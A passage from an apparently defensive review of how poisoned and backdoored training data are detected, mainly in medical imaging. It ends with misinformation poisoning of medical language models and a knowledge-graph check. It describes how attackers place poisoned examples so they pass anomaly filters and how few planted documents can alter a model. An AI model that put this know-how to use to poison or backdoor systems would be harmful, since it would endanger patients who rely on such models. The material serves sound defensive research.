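A stricter rule did worse than clustering alone. It flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. In one run with 5% poisoning, the stricter rule caught 61.7% of the poisoned images, while clustering alone caught all of them. Neither flagged a clean image. The poisoned images made up 16.2% of the class, so the top 10% could not include them all.

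### Why both detectors failed on CIFAR-10

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images, yet clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs. The likely cause is the 35% limit. Suppose the dataset has N images, a share q of them originally in the target class, and the attacker moves pN images into that class from others. The class then contains qN + pN images, of which pN are poisoned, so its poisoned share is

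$$\frac{pN}{qN+pN}=\frac{p}{q+p}$$

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call the poisoned share of a single class the class poisoning ratio, to distinguish it from the poisoned share of the whole training set. "Normal" images were 25.8% of PneumoniaMNIST, so 10% poisoning gives a ratio of 0.10/(0.258 + 0.10), or 27.9%, below the limit for flagging a group. Each CIFAR-10 class is 10% of the data, so the same poisoning gives 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10), or 50%. If k-means separated the poisoned CIFAR-10 images from the clean ones, both groups were too large to flag. Tamang confirmed the 50% share and the absence of flags but did not inspect the groups, so this explanation is not proven.

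Under this formula, an attacker needs few poisoned images to escape detection in a rare diagnosis. If a set of 10,000 images has only 100 of some disease, adding 54 poisoned images to that class pushes their share of it past the 35% limit, though they make up only about half a percent of the whole set. Raising the limit would catch them, but it would also flag more clean classes that happen to split unevenly.

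The spectral detector doesn't use the limit, and Tamang doesn't explain why it fails. The algebra in Tran and colleagues' proof suggests a reason. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance d apart, the average of the whole class is εd from the clean average and (1 − ε)d from the poisoned one. When poison is rare, the poisoned images are much further from the class average and receive higher scores. At ε = 50%, both groups are equally far from it, and squaring the scores removes the sign that shows which side an image is on.

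The toy example shows this when there are as many poisoned images as clean ones. With six poisoned images, at (9, ±2), (10, ±1) and (11, ±2), the class average moves to (6, 0). The clean images now score 25, 16 and 9, and the poisoned ones score 9, 16 and 25. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the scores no longer distinguish them, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. In the failed setting, Tamang's percentile ranks would limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of 0.778. The measured 0.545 is well below that limit, so the detector did fail, and the result is roughly what this explanation predicts.

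Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. In two of the five control runs on CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 clean images (3.46% and 3.00%), and in the other three it flagged none. Tamang could not explain the difference. The flagged images would make up 34.6% and 30.0% of a single 5,000-image class, so each case would be explained by one clean class splitting unevenly enough for the smaller part to fall below the 35% limit. Chen and colleagues saw such splits. A developer who trained only once would need a further check, such as Chen and colleagues' retraining test, to tell this false alarm from an attack.

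The medical result is encouraging, but it comes from one author and one dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, a trigger square of the same relative size would be more than 200 pixels across, and any radiologist would notice it. Tamang did not test subtler triggers, such as the change of tone in the skin-lesion attack by Feng and colleagues, or an attacker who tries to avoid detection. Tamang also tested no poisoning rate below 1%, which is forty times the rate when 250 images in a set of a million are poisoned (0.025%).

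Even for a simple patch on CIFAR-10, results vary between laboratories. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* reports an experiment with 1.5% of the training set poisoned, in which the backdoored network correctly classified about 87% of ordinary images but only about 20% of triggered ones. Removing the examples that activation clustering flagged and retraining left accuracy on triggered images at 20%, and using spectral signatures instead raised it only to 31%. Tamang's clustering had found over 90% of the poisoned examples at similar poisoning rates, so the choice of network, attack and settings seems to matter a lot.

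### Changing the training so that poison stands out

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both depend on ordinary training happening to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue that this gives up an advantage, because the defender controls the training once the attacker has supplied the data. The defender can therefore choose a procedure that forces a separation, even if the resulting model is useless for anything else.

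Their method, *confusion training*, needs a small set of images that the developer trusts to be free of triggers. They used 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The developer first trains a network normally on the suspect data, then continues training it on two kinds of batch at once. One contains suspect data with its given labels. The other, which is weighted more heavily, contains trusted images with deliberately wrong labels that change at random at every step so that the network can't memorise them.

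The wrong labels destroy what the network has learned about ordinary features, until it can no longer recognise a frog or a lorry. But the trusted images contain no triggers, so the network keeps its association between a white square and the target class. It therefore misclassifies most clean training images but still gives the poisoned ones the attacker's label. The developer flags every image whose label the network still predicts. In practice, Qi and colleagues repeat the process several times, each time discarding the images that the network fits worst, so that poison makes up a growing share of what is left.

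They tested confusion training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on a set of traffic signs, each using as little poison as would still work. It found at least 94% of the poison in every test and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering found all the poison from a BadNets patch but none from six of the other attacks. Spectral signatures also found all the BadNets poison, but only 18% from an attack called Trojan.

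Some backdoor attacks aim to evade detectors that rely on the model's representations. The attacker adds the trigger to extra images but leaves their labels correct, so the trigger predicts the target class less reliably. The network then amplifies the trigger less, and the representations of poisoned images lie closer to those of clean ones. Against one such attack, spectral signatures found 1.1% of the poisoned images, activation clustering found none, and confusion training found 96%.

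With only 250 trusted images, confusion training flagged up to 21% of the clean data. It was also unreliable with two of the four network designs that Qi and colleagues tried. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, it would wrongly flag about 35,000 images in a set of a million.

Qi and colleagues tested their method on photographs, traffic signs and computer malware, but not on medical data. On X-rays with only two labels, it might also flag honest labelling errors. If the labels are "pneumonia" and "clear", the only wrong label for an X-ray showing pneumonia is "clear", so confusion training teaches the network to reverse its answers. If a radiologist had mistakenly marked an untampered X-ray of pneumonia "clear", that label would match the reversed answer, and the method would flag it. This could help a developer who also wants to find honest errors, but in collections with many of them, the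 poisoned examples would be hard to pick out.

### Heatmaps

A *heatmap* shows which parts of an image most affected the model's output, usually as bright colours laid over the original. It lets a person use medical knowledge that the detectors lack. If the model labels an X-ray "clear" mainly because of a few pixels in the bottom-right corner, outside the patient's body, a radiologist will know something is wrong.

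SentiNet, one of the detectors in Qi and colleagues' comparison, automates this idea by looking for abnormal regions in heatmaps. On CIFAR-10, it found 100% of the poisoned images when the attacker used a BadNets patch, which occupies one small region. It found only 2.2% when the attacker blended a faint pattern into the whole image, because no single region stands out. In both tests, it flagged 5% of the clean images.

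These were small photographs, but the limitation should carry over to medical images. Heatmaps could reveal a stamped square or a stray symbol on an X-ray, but a trigger that changes the tones of a whole skin photograph would probably produce a normal-looking heatmap. Heatmaps also take time to read, so it would be sensible to run another detector first and have a radiologist check only the heatmaps of the flagged images (250 in the earlier worked example) instead of all 10,000.

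### A hospital marker that looks like a trigger

A bright spot in the corner of a heatmap may come from an innocent feature that the model associates with pneumonia, like the scanner line described earlier, rather than tampering. For example, radiographers mark the left or right side of X-rays with small metal letters, whose shape and position vary between hospitals. Suppose 2,500 of the company's 10,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and 500 of those carry one hospital's distinctive marker, which appears on only 100 clear X-rays.

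Now suppose that no hospital uses this marker, and an insider has drawn it on the same 500 pneumonia X-rays and 100 clear ones to plant a clean-label backdoor, leaving every label correct. The images and labels could be identical in the two cases. A detector that uses only the images and labels would then give the same answer in both, so it would either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the attack in the second.

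*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* makes this argument for image data in general. Classical methods for finding corrupted data assume that clean data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve, and look for points that don't fit. Nobody knows of such a pattern for photographs or X-rays, which contain many rare but genuine features. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The training images looked plausible, but after training, adding a hat to another picture made the model more likely to label it a cat. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes the reverse case, in which patterns work as triggers in downloaded models even though nobody had poisoned their training data.

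Detectors based on representations may already ignore most natural variation. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, poisoned it, and found that k-means still separated poisoned images from clean ones rather than separating the digits. They suggest that the network had no reason to learn the differences between digits with the same label. Tran and colleagues got a similar result after merging cats and dogs into one class.

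This reply works for features that don't help to predict the label, such as a patient's height if it is unrelated to pneumonia. The hospital marker does help, so training would amplify it for the same reason it would amplify a trigger. The marked images make up 20% of the pneumonia class, below the 35% limit, so activation clustering could well flag all 500. Spectral signatures would probably give them high scores, and a heatmap would show a bright spot at the marker.

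The outcome of confusion training would depend on the trusted images. If they included enough X-rays from the hospital with the marker, their wrong labels would break the link between the marker and pneumonia, and the marked images should pass as clean. If the trusted images all came from elsewhere, the link would remain and the method would probably flag the marked images. By choosing the trusted set, the developer supplies information about which features are normal, which the suspect files lack.

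The hospital can settle the matter more directly by checking whether its radiographers use that marker and whether the images match its own archive. The check is useful even if nobody planted the marker, because a model that relies on it will make mistakes at other hospitals. If the 500 images show genuine pneumonias, deleting them would remove a fifth of the company's examples of the disease.

### Assumptions that a defender can check

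The argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* implies that every detector depends on some assumption about the data or the attack, which an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean representations are separated, which fails when the attacker adds triggered images with correct labels. Other defences assume a small trigger, which fails when the trigger is a larger object such as a hat. This doesn't rule out detection, because a defender can still state the assumption and test whether it holds.

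Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images that contain a certain feature, after training on exactly k other images that contain it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

For a backdoor, g must start low, because a model that has never seen the trigger doesn't predict the attacker's label, and it must end high for the attack to succeed. The trigger's strength must therefore be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

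Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each setting. If the trigger is the strongest feature, their estimate of its strength should be highest on the poisoned images. In seven settings, the estimate separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 0.609. Each subset in that setting contained half of a dataset that was 5% poisoned. With that many poisoned images, adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they reduced the subsets to 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

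In the eighth setting, the researchers could see that the assumption had failed, and find out why, because they knew which images were poisoned. A hospital would not know this. A developer could instead plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the data and check whether the detector finds it. Success would support the assumption only for triggers of that kind and in that quantity. For example, detecting 500 images with white squares would be little evidence that the detector could find 50 X-rays with slightly altered tones, so the developer would need to test those separately.

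The assumption also doesn't separate planted features from natural ones. If the hospital marker were the strongest feature in the X-ray collection, Khaddaj and colleagues' method would flag the marked images first, and a weaker planted trigger might go unnoticed until somebody had dealt with the marker.

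## Finding harmful records by their effect and by comparison with trusted ones

The detectors in the previous section flag an X-ray because its representation is unusual, but many unusual X-rays are harmless. A developer can also look for examples that make the model worse, or for examples that resemble ones an expert has already found to be poisoned. Both methods need some trusted data, and in medicine that usually means paying physicians to check it.

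### Watching for a drop in accuracy

In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), which first appeared online in 2014, three years before BadNets, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues attacked six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. They generated records that, once added to the training set, either made a chosen diagnosis more likely or simply caused errors. The attacker did not always need to see the training data. Summary statistics could be enough, and in some cases the attack worked with no access at all, though less well. As a countermeasure, they tracked several measures of accuracy and looked for deviations.

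A hospital could look for harmful X-rays by retraining its pneumonia model after each new batch and checking the model's accuracy. If accuracy fell after a batch from one clinic, the hospital would have a reason to inspect that batch. But the hospital could not tell from the drop which images were responsible, and an honest clinic with unusual patients could also cause a drop.

### The data Shapley value

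*Leave-one-out* judges a single record by training the model with and without it, but this fails when records duplicate each other. Suppose the training set contains two copies of an informative X-ray. Validation accuracy is 80% with one copy or both, but 50% without either, which makes the model useless. Leave-one-out values each copy at zero because deleting just one doesn't change accuracy. Poison added in bulk is hard to find for the same reason. If 250 similar images do the damage, deleting one changes almost nothing.

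Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, avoid this by borrowing the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's reward among its members. A record's *data Shapley value* is its average contribution to validation performance over all subsets of the other records:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here D is the training set of n records, S is any subset that leaves out record i, and V(S) is the validation performance of a model trained on S. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of the same size as S, so the formula averages record i's contributions within each size and then averages across sizes. Ghorbani and Zou allow any constant in front. Setting it to 1/n makes the values add up to the total improvement from training and gives the two copies above 15 points each.

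Apart from the choice of that constant, this is the only formula that meets three conditions. A record that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two interchangeable records get equal values, and if the performance score is the sum of two scores, a record's value is the sum of its values under each score.

Now add a third X-ray, C, with the wrong label, to the two copies A and B. The accuracies below are invented:

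| Training records | Validation accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 50% |
| A alone, or B alone | 80% |
| C alone | 40% |
| A and B | 80% |
| A and C, or B and C | 60% |
| A, B and C | 68% |

Adding C to an empty training set lowers accuracy by 10 points. Adding it to A alone or B alone lowers accuracy by 20, and adding it to both lowers it by 12. C's value is the average of these three changes, −14 points. The same calculation gives A and B 16 points each. The three values add up to 18, the difference between the accuracy with all three records (68%) and with none (50%). A negative value means the record lowers accuracy on average.

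Nobody can do this exactly for a real dataset. A set of 2,000 images has 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 603 digits, and each would need its own trained model. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put the records in a random order.
2. Add them to the training set one at a time, retrain, and note how much each one changes validation performance.
3. Once performance is very close to that of the full dataset, stop and count the remaining records as contributing zero.
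4. Repeat with new random orders and average each record's contributions until the averages settle.

This still takes a lot of retraining, so it suits small, simple models. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values*, a 2020 paper on extending the method, adds that the values apply only to one fixed dataset and become computationally demanding when new data arrive regularly, as they do in a hospital archive.

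### Mislabelled chest X-rays

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2020), in *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value*, applied the method to ChestX-ray14, a public dataset whose labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. They used 2,000 X-rays for training, 200 of them labelled as pneumonia, 500 for validation and 610 for testing. To reduce the computation needed for retraining, they used a pretrained network to turn each image into 1,024 numbers, and fitted only a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to those numbers.

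Three radiologists then relabelled 300 of the training images without seeing the original labels or the values. Tang and colleagues took the majority vote as the correct label:

| | 100 lowest-value images | 100 highest-value images | 100 random images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Originally labelled pneumonia | 13 | 100 | 5 |
| Mislabelled | 65 | 22 | 20 |
| All three radiologists agreed | 28 | 31 | 67 |

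Of the 65 mislabelled images in the lowest group, 52 showed pneumonia that the dataset had recorded as absent. When Tang and colleagues removed images, starting with the lowest-valued, and retrained, accuracy on the test images improved, though they plot the improvement without stating its size. Removing images at random, or by their leave-one-out values, had little effect. However, the test labels came from the same report-reading software, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with labels that are often wrong.

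The 100 lowest-value images were therefore a good place to look for errors, but they contained only a minority of them. If 20% of the random sample was mislabelled, the whole training set had about 400 wrong labels, and about a sixth of these were in the lowest 100 images. Deleting every image with a negative value would be a poor alternative, because it would remove 830 images (41.5% of the set), at least half of them correctly labelled.

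A wrong label also does not always lower an image's value. The 22 mislabelled images in the highest-value group all showed some other abnormality, and 10 had an opacity of a kind that often indicates pneumonia. Genuine pneumonia cases were rare in the training set, so these images still helped the classifier.

A low value does not imply tampering either. Ghorbani and Zou used UK Biobank health records to value each of the 22 contributing centres rather than individual patients. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of patients with and without a later diagnosis did not differ significantly. They suspect that such departures from the overall pattern explain the negative value.

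Medical researchers have continued to use the method. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes it as increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare, and cites three medical studies from 2021 and 2023 besides the one by Tang and colleagues. Its popularity is weak evidence that it finds poisoned records, though, and the errors in the chest X-ray experiment were accidental. A crude label-flipping attack would produce the same kind of error, so the method should find some of the flipped labels, but this reasoning doesn't extend to backdoors.

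### Why a backdoored image can have an ordinary value

Data Shapley values reflect only the harm that shows up on the validation set. Suppose C in the example is a pneumonia X-ray with a white square in the corner and the label "clear", and training on it changes the model's predictions only for images with the square. The validation images have no squares, so adding C to any subset leaves accuracy unchanged. C's value is therefore exactly zero by the first of the three conditions. Most values in the chest X-ray data were close to zero, so C would not stand out.

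Even when a backdoor slightly lowers accuracy on clean images, each poisoned image accounts for very little of the drop. In the skin-lesion attack by Feng and colleagues, dividing the drop equally would give each poisoned image roughly 0.0004 percentage points, whereas the smallest measurable change on a validation set of 500 images is 0.2 points. Clean-label poison could even have a positive value, because a correctly labeled image of a healthy chest with a barely visible alteration still helps teach the model what healthy lungs look like.

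Some backdoored images may still score low. Early in a random order, the training set contains too few stamped images for the model to learn the square, so a stamped pneumonia image labelled "clear" has the same effect as any other mislabelled image. The same could happen throughout the order if the developer uses a fixed pretrained network, as Tang and colleagues did, and the square barely changes that network's representations. Tang and colleagues did not test a backdoor, so their results don't show how often either would happen.

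Adding triggered images with correct labels to the validation set would expose the harm, but a developer who could make such images would already know the trigger. After the model fails in use, the hospital may have a triggered image, and influence functions can then estimate how much each training example affected the model's prediction on it.

### Comparing suspects with a few verified examples

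*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes Reject on Negative Impact, a 2008 defence that uses both an example's effect and a comparison with trusted data. It trains one model on trusted data alone and another on the same data plus one suspect example, and rejects the example if the two models differ significantly. Koh and colleagues point out that a developer with a large trusted set could simply train on it and ignore everything else. They left open whether a small trusted set would be enough.

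In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) try to defend a model using only 22 verified images. Earlier defences of this type used between 100 and 10,000 images, all assumed to be clean. Han and colleagues use two confirmed poisoned images and two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all taken from the suspect training set. They reason that clean examples show only what normal data look like, whereas a confirmed poisoned image also shows where the attack is.

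A network trained on so few images would just memorise them. SAGE therefore trains its network on a separate collection of photographs, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar representations, and then leaves it fixed. It measures the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their representations, $z_i$ and $z_j$:

$$\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

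The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each suspect image i then gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

G is the verified set, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. The number τ, which SAGE learns along with the network, controls how much the most similar examples dominate. SAGE deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

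With τ = 13, an image whose similarity is 0.9 to both verified poisoned images and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.83, so SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.8, it would score 0.27 and stay. The score depends heavily on τ, and the paper's appendix reports about 13 in one place and 3.5 in another for what appear to be the same settings. At 3.5, the first image would score only 0.22 and would also stay.

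Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on targeted clean-label attacks, including feature collision, with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000. On average, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them, depending on the attack, and attack success fell to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were clean, so it wrongly removed about 0.6% to 1% of all the clean images. At that rate, a set of a million X-rays would lose between 5,500 and 10,000 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, which is more varied, with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the 250 poisoned images, though attack success still fell from 30% to 10%.

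Clean-label backdoors were harder. The attacker poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and Han and colleagues compared SAGE with other defences, including two from the previous section. The numbers are attack success rates after cleaning and retraining:

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | Confusion training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 9.9% |
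| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.8% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

The three "Wicked" attacks add their triggers only to the images that help the attack most. Activation clustering was almost useless against them, and confusion training did much worse than in Qi and colleagues' own tests. SAGE did better, but the backdoors still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered images, which is dangerous. Another defence, FLARE, cut the success rate of all three attacks to about 10% or less, but it also reduced clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%.

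The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took equal numbers of examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the examples at random. For X-rays, the verified set should probably be balanced across hospitals and scanners as well as diagnoses, because SAGE, like confusion training, might flag clean images from a hospital missing from the set.

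Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on medical data, and they warn that it may do worse on medical images because its network was trained on ordinary photographs. They also did not test what happens when an expert mistakenly verifies a poisoned image as clean.

### What checking costs when the reviewers are physicians

That last mistake is likely. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. A radiologist's medical knowledge would mostly help in judging whether the label fits the image, and in a clean-label attack the label does fit. Someone would have to compare the file with the original from the scanner to verify that the image is clean, and a data manager could do that as well as a physician.

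Earlier defences are very sensitive to poisoned examples in their supposedly clean set. In the same study, five of them failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and one did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

Labels need physicians, usually more than one. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 trusted images for confusion training. If three radiologists labeled that many, they would need 6,000 readings, or 100 hours at a minute each. A SAGE-style set with two clean X-rays for each of two diagnoses at each of 50 hospitals would have only 200 images and take ten hours. Some of those readings would not produce a usable label. In the chest X-ray study, the three radiologists agreed on only 67 of the 100 random images. If a developer kept only the images they agreed on, the trusted set would consist of easy cases, and a detector might treat difficult but unpoisoned images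 as suspicious.

Finding the two confirmed poisoned images could take far more work. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an inspector who never missed a poisoned image would need to check about 200 randomly chosen images to find two. With 250 poisoned images in a million, that inspector would need to check about 8,000, and one who missed 86% of them would need to check about 57,000, which would take 950 hours at a minute each. Starting with images that another detector has flagged would be better. In the earlier worked example, 32% of the flagged images were poisoned, so even the inspector who missed 86% would need to check only about 45.

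### Poison designed to pass the filter

All of these calculations assume that the attacker ignores the defence. Koh and colleagues tested attackers who take it into account. They studied *data sanitization*, in which the developer deletes the most anomalous examples before training, and tried five measures of anomaly, including an example's distance from the centre of its class, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and how badly a model trained on all the data fits it. The developer deleted the most anomalous 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data.

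The attacks still worked. Adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron email dataset, and a classifier's error from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. For Enron, that was only about 124 poisoned messages.

Koh and colleagues got past the filters in three ways. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. They kept the examples within the distance from the class centre that the filter allowed. They also chose a bad model in advance and looked for examples it fits well, which steered training towards that model without leaving badly fitted examples to delete. Poisoned examples therefore don't have to resemble genuine ones closely, as long as they fall within the region the filter accepts.

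This attacker had the big advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacked models were linear classifiers, and none of the data were medical. However, the logistic regression in the chest X-ray study is also a linear classifier, and developers often build medical models by training such a classifier on top of somebody else's network. A hospital would soon notice if its pneumonia model's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, but two of the three attacks can also target chosen test cases, and those errors would be harder to notice.

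For some datasets, researchers can calculate an upper limit on the error that any attack of a given size could cause. These calculations showed that simple filters based on class centres protect a classifier of handwritten digits and one that separates dogs from fish, but they gave no such guarantee for the Enron or IMDB datasets. The result for dogs and fish is mildly reassuring for medical imaging because that classifier worked on a neural network's representations, as many X-ray models do.

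Other researchers have developed training methods that provably limit the influence of corrupted data, provided that the clean data meet certain statistical assumptions. Koh and colleagues considered this kind of proof the gold standard, but nobody had yet tried to break the most practical version. They also showed that if a developer could minimise the number of training errors directly, 3% poison could add only about 3 points of error on the training set. Ordinary training minimises a smoother measure, in which a few examples can each count for far more than one error, so there is room for improvement.

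They were sceptical that better anomaly detectors alone would solve the problem. Information from outside the files may help more. One early method used the time at which each example arrived, assuming that an attack shows up only in short intervals. This method might catch an insider who added 250 X-rays in a week, but not the recruits in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, who spread their appointments over a year or more.

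Verified poisoned examples are another source of outside information. Placing poisoned images close together helps them pass a nearest-neighbour filter, but SAGE could then use one confirmed image to find the rest. Spreading them out makes them harder for SAGE to find this way but easier for the filter to catch, and Han and colleagues expect that it would also make each image less effective. They have not yet tested SAGE against an attacker who spreads the images out.

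## Checking the text behind medical language models

Unlike an X-ray, a sentence in a language model's training text has no separate label that a reader can compare it with. A web page that falsely describes a drug as safe in pregnancy can be fluent and carefully argued, so a reader has to know about the drug to spot the error. The page also needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat the claim to everyone who asks.

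Training sets are also far too large for people to read. One model described below was trained on 104.7 billion tokens, equivalent to about 175 million articles of 600 tokens each. At two minutes an article, one person would need around 2,900 working years to read them. Goh and colleagues call expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

Planted medical falsehoods are harder to find among the many that people wrote sincerely. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched large public training corpora for 12 pairs of terms linked by disputed or debunked claims, such as vaccines and autism. A non-negligible share of the documents they found supported these claims, which models sometimes repeated.

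### Misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how planted articles affect a model. They sorted the sources in The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training, by how well people moderate them. They classed PubMed papers and abstracts, which supply most of the collection's medical terms, as stable. They classed web crawls and user-submitted subtitles as vulnerable, and the web crawl also supplies a significant share of the medical terms. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes one way an attacker can plant an article, which is to hide it in a web page as invisible text that a crawler still collects.

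Alber and colleagues targeted topics in general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, and ran separate experiments on vaccines. For each targeted term, they had a language model write 5,000 fake articles that contradicted accepted practice. Other medical terms served as controls. The researchers replaced a set share of the training text with text from the fake articles, without posting anything on the web.

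Researchers at NYU Langone trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. For the poisoned models, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text with misinformation. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with poisoned shares as low as 0.001%. All of these models were much smaller than GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which NYU Langone mistakenly described as the models the team had poisoned.

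To measure harm, the team gave each model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Reviewers read hundreds of these passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. The smallest share of poisoned training text that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase at 4.8%, which could mean percentage points or a relative rise.

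For the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.001% is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 fake articles. That is about seven times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Competition from accurate text, discussed earlier, could explain the gap, but the comparison is loose because the two experiments measured very different effects.

Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies on poisoned models: an instruction to follow the best evidence, extra context from 23 million PubMed abstracts, and further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. But these models were not trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial chatbot.

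### Why the exams missed it

The poisoned models did as well as the clean one on standard tests, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. These exams cover all of medicine, so few of their questions would concern the handful of poisoned topics. MedQA's English test set has 1,273 questions. If poisoning made a model miss five questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, its score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 points for a model with 50% accuracy.

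Developers can ask a model directly about suspect topics only if they know which topics to suspect, and Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that a correct answer doesn't rule out poisoning. They trained language models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then had a fixed program choose a capital from eight cards using only the model's yes-or-no answers. In one small model, 41% of the choices that switched from the true capital to the planted one involved facts that the model still got right when asked directly.

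One model was trained on misleading Facebook posts claiming that police had made more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. It then included claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text, and sometimes did so without the false number. Few of the prompts mentioned arson. A medical model trained on an invented statistic about a vaccine could similarly describe the vaccine as dangerous without repeating the statistic, so a test that looks only for the statistic would miss the damage.

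### Checking a drug claim against a knowledge graph

As a defence, Alber and colleagues check a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them. They used one called BIOS, which software compiled from PubMed papers and abstracts, and trimmed it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. Suppose a model writes that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, a stroke caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse. The check works as follows:

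1. GPT-4 reads the passage and extracts the claim as a triplet: aspirin, treats, hemorrhagic stroke.
2. A smaller language model trained on PubMed searches turns each part into a representation of 768 numbers. The program uses these to find the closest terms in the graph, so "treats" becomes "may treat". If the graph contains an exact match, the program prefers it.
3. The program looks for the triplet "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph doesn't contain it, so the program marks the claim false.
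4. If the original sentence contained a negation, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" leads to the same missing triplet, and the reversal correctly makes it true.

On whole passages, the check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times0.803\times0.919}{0.803+0.919}\approx0.857$$

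The false-positive rate can be calculated from these figures and the check's overall accuracy, 78.1%. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The harmful passages that the check missed were 0.081h of the total, and its precision of 80.3% means that the harmless passages it wrongly flagged were about 0.225h. Together these errors account for the 21.9% of passages that the check misclassified, so h is about 71%. The wrongly flagged passages were therefore 16% of the total, while all harmless passages were 29%, which gives a false-positive rate of about 56%.

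The same calculation gives about 22% for a version that Alber and colleagues label "manual", apparently because people rather than GPT-4 extracted the claims. Faulty extraction may therefore explain many of the false alarms, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the manual version seems to have used a different mix of passages.

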